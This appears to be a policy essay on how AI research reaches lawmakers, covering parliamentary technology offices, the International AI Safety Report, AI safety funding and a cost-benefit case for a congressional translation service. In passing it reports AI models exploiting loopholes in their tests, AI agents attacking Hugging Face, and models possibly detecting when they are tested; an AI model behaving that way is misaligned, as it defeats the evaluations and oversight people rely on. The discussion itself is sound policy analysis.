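Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had an office of technology assessment since 1990, run under contract by a research institute in Karlsruhe. Transformer credits the office's survival with making Germany one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT's release. A standing office can start work on a new technology at once because it already has staff and a procedure for choosing subjects. But an early study can become outdated quickly, and publishing one does not show that members of the Bundestag learned more from it than members of Congress learned elsewhere.

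Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with charitable money. Parliament took over its funding in 1993 and made it permanent in 2001, so donors have at least once paid for a trial that a legislature later adopted. The office is best known for its briefings, which are usually about four pages long and which outside experts review before publication. It published an introduction to AI in December 2023, but García Martínez of ControlAI found that most of the parliamentarians she met knew only a little about the subject. They may not have read the introduction, or it may not have answered the questions she raised.

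Unlike either parliamentary office, the UK AI Security Institute can test the most advanced models itself. In November 2024, it and its US counterpart published the results of their pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute's staff can therefore tell ministers what they have seen a model do, while most advisers have to rely on published research or a company's account. The government has exempted the institute from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it can compete for specialists, which Congress has not managed to do.

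However, the institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry, and it advises ministers first and Parliament second. Opposition MPs cannot direct its work the way congressional committee chairs could direct OTA's. It also depends on developers' cooperation, because no British law requires them to hand over a model before release. A body with both the institute's ability to test models and the subpoena power of OTA's board would have much better access to what companies know than either has had.

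### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a broader review than any single legislature could easily afford. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and a team of more than 30 people writes the text. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the administrative staff.

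Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A complete draft then goes to senior researchers, companies and civil society groups, and to a panel with members nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and about 30 civil society groups reviewed the 2026 edition, a far more even balance than in British ministers' meetings about AI. The writers decide which comments to accept.

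The people involved disagree sharply about AI. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that it could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that it is a normal technology whose effects will spread over decades. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent any individual contributor's views.

The International AI Safety Report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Many governments took part in the review, but the members of the international panel gave only technical feedback, and no government formally accepted the findings. By contrast, government delegates approve the summary of each major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which makes the summary hard for governments to disown but gives them a chance to weaken it. Bengio and colleagues kept control of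 their text but can claim less official agreement for it. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, is not among the 29 countries listed, although American researchers and companies contributed.

Bengio and colleagues address disagreement about the future partly by listing possible outcomes and what might cause each one. They call it "plausible" that progress before 2030 could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research. An expert who gives a plateau a 10% chance and one who gives it a 70% chance could both accept this wording. A legislator learns which outcomes to prepare for and which signs to watch for, but not how likely experts think each outcome is.

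For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added OECD scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to make the range more specific. The scenarios have no probabilities attached. Xavier (2026) explains in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the OECD treats them as possible futures to plan for and considers the evidence too weak to rule any out.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. They do not say which mistake is worse, because that is partly a question of values, which they leave to elected officials.

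Deciding what to study is a matter of values too. Richard Sclove, a critic of OTA, argued that its reports gave a misleading impression of objectivity because they all depended on such choices. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues explain the change openly. But a legislator who relied on the new edition alone would read about AI that pursues its own goals, which none of the US state committees mentioned, and miss bias, which many of them discussed.

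An annual report on AI is out of date for much of the year. The team published a shorter update on capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards in November. Even so, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the evidence in the latest full edition was more than seven months old.

There is little evidence that governments use the report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and the British minister called it "an essential tool", but their governments had supported the project or were about to host a summit where it would be featured. Xavier bases a plan for public agencies on the report, which shows only that a scholar found it useful. The evidence from California is stronger. An expert group convened by the governor cited the first edition in its 2025 report on frontier AI, and the state's frontier AI law, passed later that year, refers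 to the group's work. Still, as with the congressional bills that Crowley and colleagues counted, a citation does not show that the law would have been different without the work cited.

### Singapore and the United Nations

The *International AI Safety Report* covers what researchers already know, and the Singapore Consensus covers what they should study next. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), came out in July, two months after a meeting in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Companies and countries that compete to build AI can often agree on safety research, because they lose little by sharing it.

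The first edition, in 2025, grouped research under three headings: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems after release. The second adds a fourth, societal resilience, because recent incidents have shown that prevention sometimes fails. This heading includes faster repairs to vulnerable software, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and shared reports of serious incidents.

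Its contributors call it "not a policy document", but they include a guide to what the research means for policy. The guide explains technical terms as they come up, describing "uplift studies", for example, as tests of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities. It begins each subject with what is at stake, which is what a busy aide would want to know first.

This list of research priorities is partly open to the criticism that researchers, who wrote most of it, naturally favour more research. But its contributors also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, which more research alone would not provide.

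The two documents share several contributors, so they are less independent than they look. Bengio helps lead both, and Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao advised on one and helped steer the other. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, who led the writing in Singapore, also worked on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. A minister who finds the same concern in both documents should not count it as two independent expert judgements.

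The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may offer a more independent view. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Its remit includes effects on human rights, fairness and privacy that the *International AI Safety Report* now largely leaves to others. Unlike the other two efforts, it has a mandate from a body in which every UN member state has a vote, though that alone will not make its reports clear or quick.

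### Slow and cautious, but shared

Consensus documents take months to write and review, and their authors tend to settle on wording that nobody will object to. Both faults matter in AI. Caution can also mislead. GAO's 2019 dismissal of broadly capable AI probably sounded prudent to most readers, but a committee that relied on it would have been badly prepared for the next few years.

A legislator needs sources that opponents will find hard to dismiss. Democratic and Republican committees and think tanks have tended to cite different scientific papers, and each side can find an AI expert who agrees with it. When Hinton and Narayanan have both advised on a text, and OpenAI and its critics have both reviewed it, neither side can easily call it the other's propaganda. The same is true between countries. China and Britain both nominated experts to the panel that reviewed the *International AI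 Safety Report*. Their governments may never agree on a limit to AI development, but their officials could at least start from the same description of the risks.

The delay also does little harm to the parts of a report that cover slow-changing subjects, and legislatures can make up for the rest by giving members a specialist to ask. Suppose an aide had wanted to understand the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* could have told her that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in their tests. A specialist at GAO could then have told her what investigators knew about the attack and which parts of the February report were out of date.

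## The case for funding translation, and what it would have to achieve

GAO's specialists and the writers of the *International AI Safety Report* already explain some AI research to lawmakers. People who want donors or governments to pay for much more of this work rely on five premises, often without spelling them out:

1. Decision-makers lack knowledge about AI that would change some of their decisions.
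2. Markets and universities produce too little explanation.
3. AI companies explain their technology, but only in part.
4. Translators could supply the rest at a bearable cost.
5. Better-informed decisions would be better decisions.

The argument needs all five, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Missing knowledge and missing sellers

Many lawmakers lack knowledge about AI. About half of local US officials say they would not feel adequately informed, and 18 state committees wrote reports on AI without mentioning that it might pursue its own goals. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that ControlAI has met lawmakers more than 300 times, and that most had never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction from artificial superintelligence (ASI). The three writers are asking donors for money, but other people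 who brief lawmakers describe similar experiences.

It is less certain that the missing knowledge would change decisions. Legislators in Zelizer's trial backed away from a bill when they learned of a flaw in it, and Brazilian mayors adopted a new kind of tax letter. But nobody has shown that learning about AI changed a vote on an AI bill.

Economists would expect a shortage of explanation because it is a public good. One person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. Suppose a clear note on the testing clause of an AI bill costs $5,000 to write and check, and gives each of 200 legislative offices $100 worth of help. The note is worth $20,000 in total, but no office will pay $5,000 for it, and an office that did could forward it to the other 199. A publisher can sell subscriptions instead, as several do in Washington, but companies and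 lobbyists can pay the most, so the publisher has reason to write for them.

The market still produces an enormous amount of material about AI, because people will pay for alarm, entertainment and investment tips. The shortage must be of material they won't pay for, such as a careful page on what counts as a safety test. The claim that universities neglect explanation because careers reward new results has weaker support, mostly the testimony of Olah, Carter and the other editors of Distill, who had tried to change this and given up.

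There is fairly good evidence that companies give policymakers a partial account of AI. Industry dominated British ministers' meetings about AI, and the pattern in Brussels was similar. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 senior-level European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

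Miotti and colleagues give an example of what such an imbalance can hide. At a 2023 Senate hearing, a senator read out Sam Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, and asked whether he had meant the effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, later pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which was still much vaguer than his 2015 warning. The senators heard this answer only because another witness knew what Altman had left out.

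Translators seem affordable, but the main constraint may be people rather than money. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A translator has to understand the research, so some of the best candidates are already doing research.

The idea that better information leads to better decisions is mostly an assumption, though a sensible one. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that someone who decides alone and handles probabilities correctly cannot expect to do worse with more information, because she can always ignore it. But legislators do not decide alone, and they may weigh the information badly, as the Brazilian officials did, or use it to help a donor at the public's expense. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can also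 leave a whole group worse off. If everyone learned today whose house would burn down next year, nobody could insure against fire.

### What funders pay for now

In 2024, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood.

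Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026, though many are guesses and some money appears twice because funders give to each other.

None of these funders gives a separate figure for communication. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving takes applications for media under the same heading as training, events, shared offices and career advice. Someone could add up the spending on media using Trace, Manifund's database of grants, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and may have made mistakes.

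Even a complete list would leave some cases hard to classify. Epoch AI, which will get $68 million from Coefficient Giving over three years, collects data on AI's progress and publishes it in charts that journalists and officials can read. This work could reasonably count as either research or the best-funded translation in the field.

The only estimates of spending on communication cover advocacy, and they come from people with a grievance. The former employee who wrote about the closure of the Center for AI Policy guessed that direct advocacy gets about $20 million of the $800 million spent each year on AI safety, or 2.5%, and thought the true share was very probably between 1% and 15%. The centre's director counted about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates in US work on AI governance, a ratio of 3.6 to one. Advocacy's share of people is much higher than its share of money, partly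 because the director left out technical laboratories, which spend heavily on staff and rented computers. Both estimates date from 2025, before the large rise in research funding.

If all direct advocacy on AI safety costs roughly $20 million, a $100 million advisory office for Congress would cost five times as much, but only a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year.

Some funders of basic science pay for public discussion much earlier. In *Funding for AI and Other Discoveries*, Smith explains why the Kavli Foundation supports centres at Berkeley and Cambridge where scientists discuss the implications of discoveries with philosophers and the public. A report that the foundation supported had found that the public usually gets involved only once a technology is in use or controversial. Smith asks what would be different if funders had done the same for AI 50 years ago.

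David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is young and easy to change, and that by the time they can see the effects, changing it has become expensive. A senator briefed on AI in 1976 would have learned nothing about language models, but an advisory office started then would have had decades of practice by the time those models appeared.

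### Will and interests

A government can know about a risk and still lose interest in it. Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank, recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park was about AI safety, while its successor in Paris in early 2025 was an "AI Action Summit" where JD Vance said he was not there to talk about safety. Whittlestone considers it reasonable to assume that better information would make decision-makers care more, but adds that this "has limits".

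Miotti and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and see the lack of basic awareness as the main obstacle. They argue that in most political fights, one group gains what another loses, so each side has to outspend the other. Everyone would lose from extinction, so a campaign against it has few natural opponents and mainly needs to tell people about the danger.

That argument works only among people who agree that the danger is large. A senator who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% wants to live just as one who puts it at 50% does, but will see a ban on superintelligence mostly as lost growth and an opportunity for any country that cheats. Companies that expect to earn billions from more capable systems have a strong interest in people believing the lower number. About half of the British parliamentarians who attended ControlAI's briefing did not sign its statement, which asked for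 much less than a ban, and they can't all have been unaware of the problem.

Knowledge is not always enough. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks after researchers, companies and campaigners had argued about it in public for months, and another fact sheet would probably not have changed his mind.

But much of lawmaking isn't like that veto. Legislators also decide how a bill defines an AI model, what an incident report must contain and how soon a company must file it. Few voters care about these details, and a legislator may have no view on them until an aide suggests one. Translation probably has its best chance of influencing legislators on these details, although company lobbyists will often see the same opportunity.

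Whittlestone's own suggestions for uninterested governments also require translators. One is to look for policies that reduce AI risk while serving a goal the government already has, such as planning for emergencies or using AI to develop vaccines. Someone then has to explain the technical problem to officials who did not ask about AI safety. Another is to prepare proposals for when interest returns, which requires someone to have the explanation ready before officials ask.

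### Whose view, and whose money

Experts disagree about AI, so whoever pays for translation can influence which experts lawmakers hear. Miotti and colleagues want people to be aware specifically of the risk of extinction from superintelligence. They think a vague dislike of AI is not enough and sometimes does harm. As campaigners, they are free to choose their message, but a donor who paid for that message and called it a neutral briefing would mislead lawmakers.

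An accurate account of expert opinion would include people who fit neither camp. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously but wants light regulation because he expects early laws to lock in bad rules. A translator hired to raise concern would be tempted to quote him on superintelligence and leave out his views on regulation.

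A funder can reduce this influence by paying for a service and letting lawmakers choose the questions, as the congressional trial on child policy did. It can also appoint a board whose members disagree, much as the law gave each party half the votes at OTA. Even with both measures, the translator still decides which fact to put first. But lawmakers who decline the service are still exposed to influence, because companies have already chosen a view to translate and have the budgets to repeat it.

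Critics have also attacked AI fellows in Congress because of who paid them. Even accurate translation is useless if nobody trusts the translator. Some funders now try to remove the financial motive. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving will by default give all its shares in the AI companies it invests in to a malaria charity. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

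The OpenAI Foundation could not easily adopt such a rule, because it owns a large part of OpenAI. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in 2026, more than any other funder on the list except Coefficient Giving. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. A translator who accepted its money would have to explain to every aide they briefed on OpenAI's safety tests why the briefing was independent.

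Donors with no financial stake may still object to what a translator says. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on AI risk, withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A funder may have good reasons not to support someone, but a translator who could lose a salary over one sentence will write cautiously. Grants that last several years, and that the donor cannot cancel over the content of a briefing, would help. Public funding would not solve the problem, since opponents called OTA biased even though taxpayers funded it.

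### Attention that backfires

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that campaigns often bring about what they oppose. *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a version of ControlAI's plan on the Alignment Forum, mentions his view that environmentalists have done serious collateral harm. The plan attributes this harm to a lack of focus, which let the movement become tied to other causes and led it to oppose nuclear power. It predicts that a campaign about extinction alone will stay out of party politics.

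They may be too hopeful. The political scientist Frances Lee found in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) that senators divide more along party lines on a subject once a president takes it up, even one that has little to do with ideology, such as space policy. If that holds for AI, publicity is the main danger, because it gives party leaders a reason to take sides. ControlAI would spend $16 million of its $50 million on advertising and expects about two billion views in the United States. An aide who asks a specialist what a clause means doesn't attract that kind of attention, though even Zelizer's quiet briefings mainly swayed legislators who already leaned towards a bill.

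Lawmakers who learn how capable AI is becoming might also decide to build it faster. A defence committee could hear a careful talk on AI and cyberattacks and respond by tripling the budget for AI weapons. This risk was greater when few governments had noticed the technology. By 2026, the US and Chinese governments largely understood that AI could make a country powerful, but they had heard much less about how poorly developers can control what they build. A briefing that covers both capabilities and the difficulty of control seems less likely to speed up the race than one about capabilities alone, but no experiment has tested this.

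### Translation or more research

A donor could instead give the same money to researchers, who can produce new knowledge. Coefficient Giving's largest grants suggest that it considers research the better use of at least most of its money.

However, research meant to inform policy has an effect only if somebody uses it. Suppose $1 billion of research produces 100 findings a year that matter to lawmakers, who use two of them. Another $100 million of equally productive research would bring the total to 110 findings, of which lawmakers would use 2.2. If the $100 million paid for translation instead and raised the share used from 2% to 3%, lawmakers would use three of the original 100. In this made-up example, translation is the better use of the money if it raises the share by more than 0.2 percentage points.

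The example covers only part of what research is for. An engineer can apply a new method of monitoring AI agents even if no legislator has heard of it, and a good enough method might make some laws unnecessary. Translation also competes with research for people. If a programme hired its 30 translators from laboratories, research would lose the experiments they would have run. The programme would take less from research if it hired science journalists, teachers and former congressional aides, and paid researchers for a few hours of checking.

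### When would it pay?

Zach Graves's estimate of $100 million a year for a modern OTA comes to about $187,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress. The service is worth its cost if

(chance that the information changes a decision) × (value of the change) > cost

The other inputs here are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that changing one member's vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding a question worth $10 billion to the public. Changing a vote is worth $10 million on average, so to break even, the service would have to give each member a 1.9% chance a year of changing a vote because of it, which means about ten members a year across Congress.

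It may be simpler to consider decisions by Congress as a whole. A badly drafted testing rule that cost 100 companies $10 million each and made nobody safer would be a $1 billion mistake. To justify $100 million a year, a service would need a 10% chance each year of preventing such a mistake, not counting any that GAO or a lobbyist would have caught anyway.

Information can also change a decision for the worse. If 60% of the changes are improvements and 40% are equally harmful, the net benefit is a fifth of what it would be if all were improvements. The chance of changing a decision would then have to be five times as high to justify the funding.

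| Value of one changed decision | Yearly chance needed if every change is an improvement | Yearly chance needed if 60% improve matters and 40% do equal harm |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 50% | Cannot break even |
| $1 billion | 10% | 50% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 5% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Anyone who thinks Congress will make AI decisions worth $100 billion can therefore justify the office even if its chance of success is tiny, provided that its advice clearly does more good than harm. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology, and that Congress will mostly adjust details, would need a lot of evidence to justify it.

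A smaller service would be easier to justify. Thirty specialists at $400,000 each, including offices and support, would cost $12 million a year, or about $22,000 per member of Congress. The service would pay for itself if it had a 1.2% chance a year of preventing a $1 billion mistake. The $100 million office would have nearly three-quarters of a full-time person per member. Much of its larger budget would go to full assessments, which have their own value, but the first 30 people would probably answer the most urgent questions.

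ControlAI's plan applies the calculation to extreme stakes. Miotti and colleagues think $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence, and $500 million a year about 30%. On those figures, the first ten percentage points would cost $5 million a year each, and the next twenty $22.5 million a year each. They say the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling, and a reader of the LessWrong version, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, complained that the headline claim has no other support.

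For someone who believes the ban would save humanity, the plan would be worth $50 million even if its chance of success were one in 100,000. But a research grant with the same chance of saving humanity would also be worth funding, so that donor couldn't use the calculation to choose between them. And someone who thinks a ban would mainly delay cures for diseases would give success a negative value, so a larger chance of success would make the plan worse.

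Miotti and colleagues write that the plan's 18 advocates would have the capacity to meet every member of Congress within three to six months. ControlAI's first 1.2 staff in Washington met 18 members in five months, or three per person per month. At that rate, 18 people would need about ten months, and the members who agreed to meet first were probably the easiest to reach.

### What a programme would have to show

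Neither side can say with much confidence how likely a programme is to change a decision, but a funder can at least require the programme to measure the steps that come before such a change. The targets below are suggestions, and a pilot might show that some are too easy or too hard.

| Requirement | Test | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Readers understand | Ask briefed and unbriefed aides the same questions three to six months later | Briefed aides give 20 percentage points more right answers |
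| Notes are accurate | Ask the original researchers to check each note, and have two outsiders compare it with the source | No uncorrected error in 95 of 100 notes |
| Notes arrive in time | Count the days from a major finding to the note | Five working days, with an expiry date on every note |
| Notes report disagreement | Ask researchers on each side to rate how fairly the note states their view | At least 4 out of 5 from each side |
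| Readers know who paid | Check the first page of each note and the published accounts | Every funder named, and none above a quarter of the budget |
| The service reaches more than volunteers | Count use in a random sample of all offices, including those that ignored the invitation | Half of the sample within a year |
| Questions reach researchers | Keep a log of questions and replies | Nine in ten answered within three working days |

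The comprehension test matters most. Miotti and colleagues prefer numbers so clear that a new graduate can be told to "make it go up", and they believe this keeps staff from fooling themselves. But their measures include signatures and public declarations by lawmakers, and staff can raise either number without anyone understanding more. They also expect that people will have to see each message seven to ten times to remember it. The test should measure whether people know what would have to be true for AI to kill everyone, not just whether they remember that it might.

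Few legislators will take a quiz, so researchers would have to test mostly aides. With 100 briefed and 100 unbriefed aides, and a question that half of the unbriefed aides answer correctly, researchers would probably detect an improvement of 20 percentage points but would probably miss one of 10. Asking each aide several questions would make the test more sensitive. For some questions, the correct answer should be that nobody knows, because a briefing that leaves people falsely certain has failed.

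Researchers who check a note should be able to correct facts but not block publication. This matters most when the finding comes from a company. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's evaluation of its model. A translation service that gave companies that right would soon sound like the companies it was supposed to supplement. If a researcher and a translator cannot agree, the translator can include the researcher's objection in the note.

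Checking takes time, and five days is far less than GAO needs for a two-page summary. A service could meet the limit by publishing a few checked paragraphs first and then adding to them. The expiry date would protect an aide who finds the note a year later and does not know that the systems it describes have been replaced.

Reach should be tested separately, because a programme judged only on keen offices can look more successful than it is. If a fifth of offices accept a briefing and half of those learn something, the programme can truthfully report a 50% success rate even though it has informed only a tenth of the legislature. A translation service could follow up every office it invites, as the Brazilian researchers did with mayors, and send someone to visit those that don't reply.

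The log of questions would also help researchers, who at present have to guess or ask a lobbyist what lawmakers need to know. If 40 offices ask whether a model can tell when someone is testing it, and no published study answers this for current models, a laboratory has a good reason to run that study next.

A funder could try all of this for about $24 million by paying for the 30-person service for two years and offering it at first to a random half of congressional offices. Staff talk across offices, so some aides in the other half would also learn from the briefings, and the measured difference would understate the effect. If aides in both halves still gave the same answers after two years, and few got them right, the funder should stop paying.
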